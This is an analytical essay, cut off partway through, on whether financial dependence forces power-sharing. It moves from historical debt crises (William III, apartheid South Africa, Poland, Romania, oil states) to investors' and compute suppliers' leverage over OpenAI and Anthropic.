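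Most of the Crown's lenders wanted repayment on the agreed terms. Parliament, which represented many wealthy people, turned their distrust into rules about taxes, audits and royal ministers. But lenders sometimes used credit politically. When the Tories took office in 1710, Whig financiers refused to lend to them and set off an international financial crisis. William had other reasons to compromise. He faced a war and the danger that James would return, and he knew that two kings before him had lost their thrones, one of whom was executed.

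### South Africa after 1985

South Africa's foreign creditors had no parliament to bargain for them, and the people keenest on political terms were mostly not creditors. In early August 1985, news broke that Chase Manhattan, an American bank, would stop lending to South African businesses. The rand fell 11.5% in a few hours, according to The Press's *Bank opts out, rand falls* (1985).

Other international banks then refused to renew their short-term loans. They cited unrest in South Africa and political pressure at home, according to the Los Angeles Times' *S. Africa Suspends Debt Repayments*. South Africa had about $12 billion of short-term debt due within a year, much more than it could pay from its reserves, gold and trade surplus combined.

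The government closed the foreign-exchange market on 28 August and declared a standstill on debt repayments on 1 September, according to the South African Reserve Bank. It kept paying interest but, with a few exceptions, stopped repaying what it had borrowed. The Los Angeles Times reported that 77,500 black miners went on strike the day the standstill was declared.

Until the standstill, the banks could threaten to take their money out. Now much of it was stuck in South Africa, and they needed an agreement as well. Several refused to deal directly with the government for political reasons, so the former Swiss central banker Fritz Leutwiler mediated, according to Stellenbosch University.

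For a while the banks seemed to want political change. American banks wanted reform, so they rejected a South African proposal to freeze most repayments until 1990. Leutwiler asked the government for strong signals that its reforms would continue. A December column by Fildes (1985) was titled *In South Africa, political change is now the price of credit*.

The banks settled for less in February 1986, when they agreed to renew more than $10 billion of loans due before June 1987, according to Multinational Monitor (1986). Desmond Tutu and two other church leaders had urged them not to make a deal, according to the Los Angeles Times' *S. Africa, Banks Agree on Interim Plan to End Debt Payment Freeze*. A truth commission report on the website of SABC, South Africa's public broadcaster, later described Swiss banks as coming to the government's rescue.

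In March 1987 the banks agreed to leave $13 billion of South African debt frozen until June 1990. A 1986 US law barred American banks from rolling over South African loans, but Multinational Monitor (1988) reported that they got round it because a standstill did not technically count as a roll-over. A third agreement, in October 1989, required South Africa to repay about $1.5 billion within three years. The Los Angeles Times' *S. Africa to Pay Most of Debt* reported that this agreement disappointed campaigners who had hoped to use the debt to speed up reform.

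When South Africa was in financial trouble, the British Anti-Apartheid Movement and a group called End Loans to Southern Africa ran a campaign called *No Debt Rescheduling*, which pressed banks to refuse all further loans until the government dismantled apartheid. But the campaigners did not control the money, and the banks that did could recover more of it by compromising.

Even so, ordinary lending did not resume. *Pretoria's Debt Crisis*, an analysis from the time, estimated that 25.3 billion rand had left the country since 1985, and called repayment a heavy burden despite the apparently generous third agreement. In February 1990 President F. W. de Klerk legalised the African National Congress (ANC), the main liberation movement, and released Nelson Mandela. The negotiations that followed led to an interim constitution in 1993 and the first election open to all adults in 1994. The interim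 constitution guaranteed cabinet posts to any party with at least 20 of the 400 seats in the National Assembly.

It is hard to say how much the debt contributed, because the government also faced strikes, revolt in the black townships and trade sanctions, and the end of the Cold War made the ANC look less dangerous to white voters. The banks' refusal in 1985 made apartheid more expensive to maintain, but more than four years passed before serious negotiations began. In a 1997 speech, the governor of the South African Reserve Bank blamed the debt crisis on the country's internal political problems. If officials already believed this in the 1980s, they would have known that better terms from the banks could not end the crisis.

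### Poland and Romania

Poland and Romania both borrowed heavily from the West in the 1970s. American short-term interest rates, on which the cost of much international debt depended, then rose from 9.5% in August 1979 to more than 16% in May 1981, according to the IMF's *The Crisis Erupts*. The two communist governments responded to similar debt problems in opposite ways.

When Poland's government raised meat prices in 1980, workers went on strike and formed Solidarity, an independent trade union that soon had millions of members. The government first made concessions, but in December 1981 it declared martial law and arrested the union's leaders. The government's debts kept growing and reached around $40 billion by 1989. New strikes in 1988 helped persuade the communist leaders that they could not carry out painful economic reforms without Solidarity's cooperation.

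The two sides met at the Round Table talks from February to April 1989. They agreed to reserve 65% of lower-house seats for the communists and their allies and to let anyone compete for the rest. They also agreed to create a freely elected 100-seat Senate, and a strong presidency that both sides expected to go to the communist leader, General Wojciech Jaruzelski. In June, Solidarity won every lower-house seat it could contest and 99 seats in the Senate. By September, one of its advisers was leading the government.

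Poland's commercial lenders mainly wanted repayment. Western governments, which held much of the debt, also had political aims. They suspended debt talks after Poland declared martial law, and the United States eased its sanctions as Poland released political prisoners. But Solidarity and the communists worked out how to divide the seats in parliament themselves, and the Catholic Church helped bring them together. Mikhail Gorbachev also made clear that the Soviet Union was unlikely to send troops to save the Polish government.

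In the early 1980s, Romania owed about $10 billion to foreign lenders, who asked for repayment. Its ruler, Nicolae Ceaușescu, decided to pay it all back by exporting food and fuel and rationing food, heating and electricity at home. In the spring of 1989, he announced that Romania had repaid the debt.

Ordinary Romanians suffered while Ceaușescu repaid the country's foreign lenders. But the secret police had prevented anything like Solidarity from forming, so no organised opposition could offer him cooperation in return for a share of power, and he made no pact. Protests began in Timișoara that December, the army changed sides, and a firing squad executed him on Christmas Day. Repaying the debt had made him more independent of foreigners but had probably weakened him at home.

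### How a crisis changes the terms

These four countries are well known for dramatic outcomes, so they are weak evidence of how often financial trouble leads to shared power. *The Political Economy of Democratic Transitions* (1995), by Stephan Haggard and Robert Kaufman, makes a broader comparison of twelve middle-income countries in Latin America and Asia. Authoritarian governments gave up power during economic crises in Argentina, Bolivia, Brazil, Peru, Uruguay and the Philippines, and in better economic conditions in Chile, South Korea, Thailand and Turkey. The book also covers Mexico and Taiwan, where long-dominant parties opened up more gradually.

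In an economic crisis, business owners stop supporting the government, officials and soldiers quarrel over what to do, and the government has less money to reward its friends. Haggard and Kaufman find that, compared with rulers who left in better times, those who left during a crisis generally had less control over when they left and what rules their successors inherited, and could protect fewer of their interests.

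Chile's military government handed over power in 1990 under a constitution it had written, which provided for appointed senators and let General Augusto Pinochet remain head of the army. Argentina's generals left in 1983 after a debt crisis and defeat in the Falklands War, and the next government put the junta leaders on trial.

A crisis can leave a ruler too weak to get a pact, because he no longer has enough to offer that others want. By 1983, Argentina's generals had little left to offer. An AI firm close to bankruptcy might likewise have less to bargain with than one that was only short of money for its next project, and its backers might prefer to replace its leaders.

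The comparison is better evidence about the terms on which rulers leave than about whether a crisis makes them leave. Most of the countries had transitions, so the comparison cannot establish how many authoritarian governments survived a comparable crisis. The countries also differed in many ways besides their economies, including how organised their armies and opposition parties were.

### Rulers with money of their own

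If needing other people's money encourages rulers to make concessions, rulers with money of their own should make fewer. Researchers usually test this by studying rentier states with large oil incomes.

Michael Ross's *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) compared how democratic 113 countries were between 1971 and 1997 with how much of their economy came from oil exports, allowing for differences in income and other characteristics. Countries that relied more on oil tended to be less democratic, including outside the Middle East.

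He found some support for three explanations. Governments with oil could tax less and hand out more, which is the rentier state argument. They could also spend more on their security forces. And oil wealth did not always bring the education and new kinds of work that tend to give ordinary people more political influence. Only the first explanation is about rulers not needing their subjects' money, so the overall pattern does not prove that fiscal independence prevents concessions.

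In *The Oil Curse* (2012), Ross added that oil seems to have become an obstacle to democracy only from about 1980. Foreign companies had kept much of the profit until the 1970s, when many governments took over their oil industries and began to collect it themselves. Oil gives a ruler much less independence when the profit goes to a foreign company than when he controls it.

Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo challenged the idea that oil wealth promotes dictatorship in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). They objected to comparing oil-rich countries with others, since something else might explain why some places have both oil and dictators. For instance, a state that was already weak and autocratic might come to rely on oil because it had failed to develop anything else.

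So they followed each country over time, in some cases from 1800, and asked whether it became less democratic as it relied more on oil and minerals. They also compared its progress with that of countries in the same region that had few resources. They found no long-run tendency for resource wealth to promote dictatorship, and some signs of the reverse.

Jørgen Andersen and Ross answered Haber and Menaldo in *The Big Oil Change* (2014), arguing that two centuries of data could hide a recent change. Looking separately at the years after the 1970s, they again found that oil wealth made a move to democracy less likely. Haber and Menaldo's design deals better with lasting differences between countries, but an average over two centuries is a poor test of an effect that may have begun in about 1980. The evidence supports the modest claim that large revenues under a ruler's own control can help him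 avoid concessions in some periods, but not a general rule that rich rulers never share power.

James II's imperial plan relied on the same idea, centuries before Middle Eastern states had oil revenue. He wanted revenue from outside England so that he would need to bargain less with the people who taxed and lent within it.

### When strain led to a bargain

In the English, South African and Polish cases, the ruler had no attractive way left to avoid a bargain. William did not have enough money to fight Louis. Poland's leaders had already tried repression but still faced debts and strikes. Ceaușescu, by contrast, could avoid bargaining by making his own people pay. Rulers who find a new source of money may also break old agreements. North and Weingast note that medieval kings generally repaid their debts but sometimes turned on their creditors after finding a more plentiful source. Edward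 I of England confiscated the wealth of the Jews once Italian merchants were lending on a larger scale.

A shortage of money also led to political change only when an organised group demanded it. Parliament, Solidarity and the ANC all wanted a share of power. In return, Parliament could offer taxes, Solidarity an end to strikes, and the ANC a settlement that other countries would accept. Lenders mostly wanted to be repaid. In South Africa, some talked about reform for a few months and then accepted a repayment schedule. Investors in an AI firm might do the same unless a government, or another body with different aims, made shared control a condition of funding.

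Rulers also had to need money repeatedly. William kept returning to Parliament because his revenue kept running out. A single large loan would have given Parliament one chance to set terms, and he might have ignored them once he had spent the money. Similarly, a lender who finances an AI firm one year at a time has more leverage than one who commits ten years of funding at the start, provided the firm cannot easily find another lender.

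These conditions come from a handful of cases, and each ruler was under several kinds of pressure at once. The cases suggest that financial strain can start a negotiation or weaken a ruler's bargaining position, but has seldom been enough to make him share power.

### Where a firm differs from a regime

South Africa kept its army, its courts and its territory when it stopped repaying its debts. An AI firm that stopped repaying its debts could end up in bankruptcy, where a court might put its creditors in charge or sell its models and computers to pay them. Lenders to a firm therefore have a stronger threat than lenders to a ruler. But like the investor in Aghion and Bolton's model, they may use their control only to get their money back.

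A firm's leaders can also sell it. Charles I could not sell seventeenth-century England, so his opponents had to bargain with him or fight him. The founders of a struggling AI firm might sell it to a cloud provider and leave rich, without needing the guarantees of safety that generals and dictators often seek before giving up power. The sale would transfer control to new leaders, and the public might have no more say than before.

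A firm is also subject to a government, which can restrict it even when it has plenty of money. Charles I seized bullion that merchants had left in the Tower of London and imprisoned people who refused to contribute money. A firm cannot lawfully treat its backers this way, and courts will enforce many of the agreements it makes with them. Those agreements may not last once the firm needs its backers less. The government's authority over the firm could also weaken if the government came to rely on the firm's AI for defence or administration.

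## What investors have obtained in return for their money

Investors in OpenAI and Anthropic have received very large claims on future profits and orders for their own chips and cloud services, but hardly any say in how either firm builds its AI. Both firms have repeatedly needed more money. Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion by the end of June 2026, according to Business Today's *Anthropic IPO*, and OpenAI raised $122 billion in a single funding round that closed in March. A similar dependence helped Parliament win a veto over new debt from William III, who had to keep asking it for money.

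### OpenAI's capped profits

OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it set up a for-profit subsidiary to raise money, and put the nonprofit's board in charge of it. The first investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in, and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit. Someone who invested $10 million could receive at most $1 billion, however valuable OpenAI became. OpenAI warned investors that it might never make a profit, and advised them to think of the money as a donation.

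These investors could receive profits only up to a cap and had almost no control rights. Microsoft accepted these terms, investing $1 billion in 2019 and more than $13 billion in total. It also became the only company that could sell OpenAI's technology to businesses, and Azure became the only cloud service OpenAI could run on, according to Ámbito's *Microsoft generó u$s10.000 millones con OpenAI en un trimestre*.

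Exclusive rights like these are narrow control rights. Microsoft could stop OpenAI from renting computers from Microsoft's competitors or selling through them, but it could not decide what OpenAI trained or released.

OpenAI could deny Microsoft access to any system that OpenAI's nonprofit board judged to be artificial general intelligence (AGI), because Microsoft's licence did not cover AGI. The two companies defined AGI as a highly autonomous system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work.

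### The board crisis of November 2023

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. No investor could vote to reinstate him. Microsoft had no seat on the board and learned of the dismissal only shortly before the public did.

But Microsoft offered to hire Altman and anyone who followed him, and more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave. Many of them also stood to lose money if he did not return, because a planned sale of their shares at a valuation of about $86 billion depended on the company staying intact. Other investors lobbied for his return. He was back within five days, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

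OpenAI's employees threatened to leave, which would have left the board with a company with almost no staff if it had held out. Microsoft made the threat believable because it could pay all the employees, had computers for them to work on and held a licence to OpenAI's existing models. An investor without votes can therefore affect who runs a firm if it can offer the staff somewhere else to go.

Microsoft got little for itself. OpenAI let it send a non-voting observer to board meetings, which gave it consultation at most, and Microsoft gave up the observer role in July 2024.

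The larger effect was on the nonprofit's directors, the only people outside the management who could overrule it. Their successors kept the legal power to dismiss Altman but knew that the first board's attempt had failed. That board may have been wrong to dismiss him, or may have handled it badly, but investors had still helped to weaken an outside check on the firm without replacing it.

### SoftBank's condition and Microsoft's consent

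OpenAI kept its profit cap until investors made restructuring a condition of funding. When OpenAI raised $6.6 billion in October 2024, the investors reportedly gained the right to ask for their money back if the company did not restructure within two years. In March 2025 the Japanese investment group SoftBank agreed to lead an investment of up to $40 billion but could reduce the total to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year.

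SoftBank made a specific demand, set a deadline and threatened to withhold a large sum if the demand wasn't met. This was a clear use of leverage to press for cash-flow rights, in the form of ordinary shares with no cap on their value.

OpenAI also needed Microsoft's agreement to rewrite their contract. SoftBank's deadline made delay expensive for OpenAI, which strengthened Microsoft's bargaining position. Ámbito describes nearly a year of contentious negotiations, which ended in October 2025.

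Under the terms Microsoft (2025) published, it held about 27% of the new OpenAI company, a stake worth roughly $135 billion. It could use OpenAI's models and products until 2032, even if AGI was achieved before then, and OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services. Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal on OpenAI's computing contracts, which had let it match any competitor's offer.

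OpenAI also lost the power to declare AGI on its own, since an independent panel of experts would have had to verify the claim. This term came closer to shared control than any other in these deals, because outsiders could have rejected what OpenAI's leaders said about their own technology. But the panel's verdict would have affected only Microsoft's payments and licences, and could not have stopped OpenAI from training or releasing anything.

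Microsoft could block a change that OpenAI badly wanted, a power few investors have. It traded that power for shares, technology and sales. This is strong evidence that investors will settle for returns, at least when they are also competing to sell AI and do not want to slow its development.

### What the public lost with the cap

The recapitalisation removed the limit on investors' profits, as they had wanted, but did not give them control of the board. It turned OpenAI's business into a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh the public interest alongside profits. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received a 26% stake and kept the power to appoint and remove those directors. It had planned to give up control but dropped the plan after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware.

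Whether the Foundation gained or lost financially depends on how much OpenAI eventually earns. Let *C* be the most that everyone subject to the old cap could have received, and let *V* be everything OpenAI ever pays its owners. Under the old rules, the Foundation would have received nothing until *C* was paid, and then all of *V* − *C*. Under the new arrangement, it will receive 0.26*V* if it keeps its 26%. That is more than it would have received under the old rules if *V* is less than about 1.35 times *C*, since 0.26*V* is then greater than *V* − *C*.

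Suppose *C* were $1 trillion, a figure invented for the example.

| OpenAI pays its owners | Nonprofit's share with the cap | Nonprofit's share at 26% |
|---|---|---|
| $0.8 trillion | Nothing | $0.21 trillion |
| $1.2 trillion | $0.2 trillion | $0.31 trillion |
| $5 trillion | $4 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

The change that removed the cap leaves the Foundation better off if OpenAI is moderately successful, but much worse off if OpenAI becomes extremely rich, which is the case the cap was meant for. If AI comes to do most of the economy's work, the change will have moved trillions of dollars from a body with a duty to humanity to private shareholders. New share sales reduce the Foundation's percentage, but it also has a right to additional shares if OpenAI's share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years.

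So the episode reduced the public's financial claim in the outcome where it would matter most, but left the Foundation's formal control in place. The attorneys general deserve more credit than any investor for preserving that control.

### Microsoft gives up exclusivity

The October agreement lasted six months. In February 2026 OpenAI promised to sell Frontier, its AI agent product for businesses, through Amazon's cloud. Microsoft thought this might break its contract with OpenAI and considered suing, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal* (2026). Altman and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, reportedly negotiated a settlement themselves, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*. Microsoft (2026) published the new terms in April.

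| Microsoft's right | Kind of right | From October 2025 | From April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares in OpenAI | Mainly cash flow | About 27% | Kept |
| Part of OpenAI's revenue | Cash flow | Until a panel verified AGI | Until 2030, up to a total cap |
| Licence to models and products | Use of the technology | Until 2032, exclusive before AGI | Until 2032, not exclusive |
| Exclusive cloud sales of access to OpenAI's models | Control over sales | Until AGI | Gone, though products launch first on Azure |

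Microsoft stopped paying OpenAI a share of its revenue from selling OpenAI's models. The companies also removed the AGI clause, so the expert panel, which had not yet ruled on anything, was no longer needed.

A person familiar with Microsoft's position told The Irish Times, "We gave up exclusivity in return for certainty." Microsoft traded control rights for cash-flow rights, which makes sense for both sides if OpenAI valued the freedom to sell through Amazon more than Microsoft valued the power to prevent it. Microsoft still receives a reported 20% of what OpenAI earns from sales through Amazon and Google, which it could previously block.

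Microsoft also had reason not to push too hard, because a lawsuit would have put it at odds with one of its best customers. OpenAI brought it $24.1 billion in the year to June 2026, probably about 70% of its AI sales by Bloomberg's estimate, according to Mint's *Microsoft's AI Sales Mostly Come From OpenAI, Disclosures Show*. In the following quarter, OpenAI accounted for $10 billion, about 11% of Microsoft's total revenue and more than Microsoft made from Xbox (Bishop, 2026, *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*).

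### The $122 billion round

Three companies promised $110 billion of the $122 billion that OpenAI raised in early 2026. Amazon promised $50 billion, SoftBank $30 billion, and Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, another $30 billion. The round valued OpenAI at $852 billion, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI valued at $1 trillion after record $157 billion funding round*, whose headline uses Singapore dollars.

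Amazon and Nvidia got OpenAI's business as well as shares in the company. OpenAI agreed to spend a further $100 billion with Amazon's cloud over eight years and to use large quantities of Amazon's own chips. It also committed to using computing capacity on Nvidia's next generation of processors that would draw 5 gigawatts of power. None of these terms, which are set out in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI raises $110 billion in largest-ever private tech funding round*, gave either investor a say over how OpenAI trains or releases its models.

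Amazon agreed to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, with $35 billion of it conditional on OpenAI going public or reaching AGI. OpenAI has still not gone public, and Altman said it delayed its listing to address safety concerns. Amazon nevertheless paid the $35 billion early, Darth Sahara (2026) reported in *Amazon полностью закрыла сделку с OpenAI на $50 млрд*. SoftBank, by contrast, had enforced a deadline on OpenAI's structure the year before. Insider Monkey's *Amazon (AMZN) Paid $50 Billion for OpenAI* puts Amazon's stake at roughly 5%.

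### Anthropic's five kinds of share

Anthropic separated investment from voting power much more completely, and told investors so in advance. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its stock market listing, describes five classes of share.

| Class | Holder | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and others | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
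| N | Mainly strategic business partners | None, except where the law requires | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders, which has one share | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has one share | Elects a majority of the board | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |

Anthropic's public shareholders could not outvote the founders' single Class F share even if they all voted the same way. The company warned buyers that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of any vote. Selling more shares does not dilute the Class F share. According to *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026), each founder can keep a say in how to vote it even after giving away 98% of their own stock.

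Amazon and Google own large stakes in Anthropic, but their shares carry no votes. After the listing, Amazon held 14.7% of the company and Google 13.7%, all in Class N shares, as Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Stock Jumps 38% In Nasdaq Debut After Record $107.3B IPO* reported. Amazon's 1.92 billion shares give it a larger claim on the profits than all seven founders combined, who had about 1.7 billion shares before the listing, going by the holdings in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. If Amazon sold its shares to an unrelated buyer, they would convert to Class A and gain votes, though still within the 49.9%.

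The founders could lose their majority by leaving or by disagreeing. Each has one vote on how to use the Class F share. If no majority of them agrees, the share's votes divide in the same proportions as the Class A shareholders' votes, so a split among the founders could let public shareholders decide. The share disappears if, for 90 days, fewer than three founders remain in the company that holds it. Poor performance by Anthropic has no comparable effect, whereas in the venture capital contracts that Kaplan and Stromberg read, poor results often transferred control to the investors.

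Even after the founders go, outsiders would find it hard to take over quickly. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, directors would then serve three-year terms, with about a third of the seats up for election each year.

### A trust that investors did not ask for

The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of Anthropic's seven directors, The Tech Portal reported. Anthropic designed the trust to have five trustees with no financial interest in the firm. By late October 2026 it had four trustees: the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist.

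The trust cannot dismiss the chief executive, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out, but the directors it elects could. Those directors make up a majority of the board, so the company shares control with outsiders. However, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the prospectus that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees side with them. He also thinks the trust's members make it a body more for good corporate governance than for AI safety.

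Anthropic seems to have adopted this arrangement without anyone threatening to withhold anything from it. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the law lets a public benefit corporation consider the public but does not make its directors answer to the public. The firm wanted directors with a reason to balance the public's interests with those of stockholders. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) had already made the plan public, including that the trustees were due to elect a gradually increasing number of directors. Anthropic's revenue that year was $41 million. Almost all of its investors' money arrived later, from people who could see that the trust would control the board.

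Founders therefore chose the strongest form of shared control at either firm without outsiders demanding it. This counts against the view that dependence leads to shared control. It also shows that investors will tolerate considerable outside control over a firm they want to own.

### Anthropic's listing

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. The firm and its founders sold about 980 million shares at $83 each, above the $70 to $78 range first proposed. The sale totalled $81.3 billion, making it the largest stock market listing ever. Investors ordered nearly seven times the number of shares available, according to Mascarenhas and Lipschultz in *Anthropic IPO raises $107.3 billion, surpassing SpaceX's record debut*. Investors often order more shares than they want when they expect to receive only some of them, so real demand was probably lower. The price still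 rose 17% on the first day, which suggests that many buyers went without.

Seven technology companies bought another $26 billion of shares at the same price. Observer's *Dario Amodei Takes Anthropic to Wall Street in Record $81 Billion IPO* (2026) lists the companies.

| Buyer | Sum | What it sells |
|---|---|---|
| Google | $10 billion | Cloud services and its own AI chips |
| Nvidia | $10 billion | AI chips |
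| AMD | $2.5 billion | AI chips |
| Microsoft | $1 billion | Cloud services |
| Broadcom | $1 billion | Custom chips and networking |
| Micron | $1 billion | Memory chips |
| TSMC | $0.5 billion | Chip manufacturing |

All seven investors received Class N shares, which have no general vote. Several of them make things that Anthropic would struggle to obtain elsewhere, which gave them more bargaining power than an ordinary shareholder. They still accepted fewer rights than a member of the public gets with a single Class A share.

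They may not have asked for votes. Some of the money fulfilled earlier promises. Google had already agreed to invest up to $40 billion, of which $30 billion depended on performance targets, according to SmartAsset, and its $10 billion in November reduced what it still owed. Cloud companies that compete with Anthropic may prefer non-voting shares to avoid trouble with competition regulators. A chipmaker may not care who sits on the board if it gets a large customer.

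### Why needing so much money did not give investors control

The equal-split rule helps explain this. Suppose a firm can build something worth 100 with an investor's money and something worth 20 without it, while the money would earn 30 elsewhere. If only one investor is available, a deal creates a surplus of 50. Each side gets half of that on top of its alternative, so the firm gets 45 and the investor 55. If many investors compete until the firm could get 70 from another investor, no surplus is left to split, and the investor gets only the 30 its money would earn elsewhere.

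An investor with that much competition cannot insist on a veto, because the firm can take the same money from someone who does not want one. The size of the project makes no difference by itself. If all the numbers were ten times larger, a lone investor would get 550 out of 1,000, while one of many would still get only what it could earn elsewhere, which is 300. William III also needed a great deal of money for the war he wanted to fight, but he could get it only from Parliament.

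The Paypers' *OpenAI closes USD 122 billion funding round at USD 852 billion valuation* lists dozens of investors in OpenAI's March round, including rival private equity firms, sovereign wealth funds and asset managers. OpenAI also raised more than $3 billion from individuals through banks. In November 2026 it reportedly raised another $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*).

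Competition among investors was weaker than that long list suggests. Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank provided about 90% of the March round, and very few others could invest $30 billion. If the three had jointly demanded a veto, OpenAI could hardly have replaced them with individual savers. Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia also own shares in both OpenAI and Anthropic, so they could in principle make the same demand of each, and neither firm could escape it by turning to the other's investors.

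The large investors have little reason to make joint demands. A company that supplies and partly owns two competing AI firms makes money whichever one wins, and it would make less if they built fewer data centres. Joint demands might also bring a competition lawsuit. A public listing weakens investors further because it spreads ownership from a few companies that could coordinate to a very large number of shareholders who mostly cannot. Anthropic raised in one day most of the amount that OpenAI had needed three large backers to raise.

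The rule is incomplete because it assumes that a veto is for sale, and Anthropic's founders may have been unwilling to sell one at any price. Competition among investors made it possible for the founders to keep control, but they also had to want to keep it. Had they been less determined, their investors might have received ordinary voting shares even with many others competing to invest, as investors in many other companies do.

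### What a shortage of investors would change

Anthropic went public while technology shares were falling. The Nasdaq had lost more than 11% since early October as investors worried about a possible AI bubble, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). Anthropic's valuation of about $1.5 trillion was well below the $2 trillion discussed a few weeks earlier. Any loss to Anthropic from the slump was in money rather than control, since the founders' share still carried 50.1% of the vote and the trust still elected most of the board.

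A deeper slump would reduce both the value of the project and the number of investors willing to fund it. If the project in the example were worth 70 and only one investor were left, the surplus would be 70 − 20 − 30, or 20. The firm would get 30, down from 70, and the investor would get 40. The firm's leaders might then choose, or be forced, to trade some control for better financial terms.

A firm with contracts to pay and little cash would reach that point before one with a large cash reserve, which could wait for the market to recover. Investors can also reduce their commitments without withdrawing entirely. Nvidia signed a letter of intent to put $100 billion into OpenAI but then bought $30 billion of shares instead, according to Tech Times' *NVIDIA OpenAI Investment Shrinks From $100B to $30B* (2026). OpenAI found other money, so it made no visible concession over control when its most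 important chip supplier invested less than planned.

Investor leverage would probably appear first in financial terms. New investors might insist on being repaid before existing shareholders, or pay in stages and withhold the next payment if the firm missed a target. They might then ask for board seats or vetoes over spending. At Anthropic, the clearest sign would be a new investor refusing Class N shares, or a charter change that weakened the Class F share.

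Any of these would show that investors had gained control, but the public might not benefit. An investor worried about its money could ask Anthropic to abolish the trust, since trustees with no financial interest might delay a profitable model. It could ask OpenAI's Foundation to give up its power over the board for the same reason. Investors who have pressed for structural changes have so far wanted fewer limits on profit, and a shortage of funds would give them more power to ask for this. Evidence that investors will use their leverage to restrain a firm would have to be different, such as a lender stopping payment until outside testers had approved a model.

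A weak firm may also be absorbed by a larger company before it shares control with anyone. In March 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection AI, a smaller developer, including two of its three founders, and paid Inflection about $650 million, mainly for a licence to its models. Inflection's investors recovered their money without anyone having to negotiate veto rights.

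## Who could withhold chips, computing capacity and electricity

Computing power is harder for a popular AI firm to replace than an investor's money. If one investor asks for a veto, the firm can take money from another. CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout* describes a draft of Anthropic's prospectus, in which the company says it expects growth in advanced AI to be "limited principally by the availability of compute". Anthropic also warns in the draft that suppliers could reduce that compute, charge more for it or stop providing it.

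Compute reaches an AI firm through a chain of companies. One makes the machines that print circuits on silicon, and another uses them to manufacture chips that others have designed. Memory makers supply the parts that feed those chips with data, cloud providers install the processors in data centres, and power companies provide the electricity. The companies at the start of the chain have the fewest competitors but hardly deal with AI firms. Cloud providers, near the other end, can cut off a single AI firm, but they have more competitors.

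The switching times below are rough, because they depend on how much spare capacity there is when a firm needs it.

| Stage | Real alternatives | Time to switch | Cost to a supplier of refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most advanced lithography machines | None besides ASML | Many years | Sales to one of its few large customers |
| Advanced chip manufacturing | TSMC, with Samsung and Intel well behind | A year or more to adapt a chip, several years to build a factory | Orders from a major chip designer |
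| High-bandwidth memory | Three makers | Months of testing | Little while memory is scarce |
| Chip design | Four families of chip at Anthropic | Months of engineering, plus the wait for delivery | Tens or hundreds of billions of dollars in orders |
| Cloud capacity | At least six providers at Anthropic | Months if machines are free, longer if not | Guaranteed payments, and perhaps damages |
| Electricity | Usually one grid at each site, but many sites | Often several years | Little if other customers are waiting |

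### The machines, the factories and the memory

The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits. It sells them to chip manufacturers, so it has no practical way to refuse a single AI firm. If it stopped supplying the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, Anthropic would eventually run short of chips, but so would makers of phones and laptops. TSMC could also keep using the machines it already owns, at least until they needed parts or repairs that only ASML could provide.

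TSMC manufactures chips that other companies design. Anthropic runs its models on processors from Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon, and TSMC makes the advanced processors for all four. Spreading orders over four designers protects Anthropic in a dispute with one of them, but not if TSMC's factories stop production. Samsung and Intel also make advanced chips, but a designer would have to adapt and retest a chip before switching to either, because each manufacturer's process has its own design rules.

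In its prospectus, Anthropic calls its dependence on Taiwan, and on TSMC in particular, a significant vulnerability, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. It lists natural disasters, tension with China, power-grid failures and trade restrictions as dangers. Any of these would stop TSMC from supplying its customers, even if TSMC wanted to supply them.

TSMC would find it difficult to punish one AI firm. It sells processors to Nvidia, for example, which sells them to cloud providers, which rent them to AI firms. TSMC would need Nvidia and the cloud providers to withhold the chips from that firm. It could more easily refuse to make a chip that only one firm uses, but it would lose the order and give every other chip designer a reason to look for a second manufacturer.

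High-bandwidth memory sits beside the processor and feeds it data fast enough to keep it working. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make almost all of it. When memory is scarce, any of them could refuse one buyer and sell to another. But the buyer is usually a chip designer, so memory makers, like TSMC, would find it hard to single out an AI firm.

ASML and TSMC are true chokepoints because a refusal by either would stop production of the most advanced chips. But these chokepoints are clumsy bargaining tools for the companies themselves. A government can use them better because it can order every company along the supply chain to keep chips from a named customer.

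### The chip designers

Anthropic has more choice among chip designers. Its software spreads work across all four families of chip, partly to reduce its dependence on any one supplier, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity*. Switching is still slow, and Anthropic would also have to find enough replacement chips.

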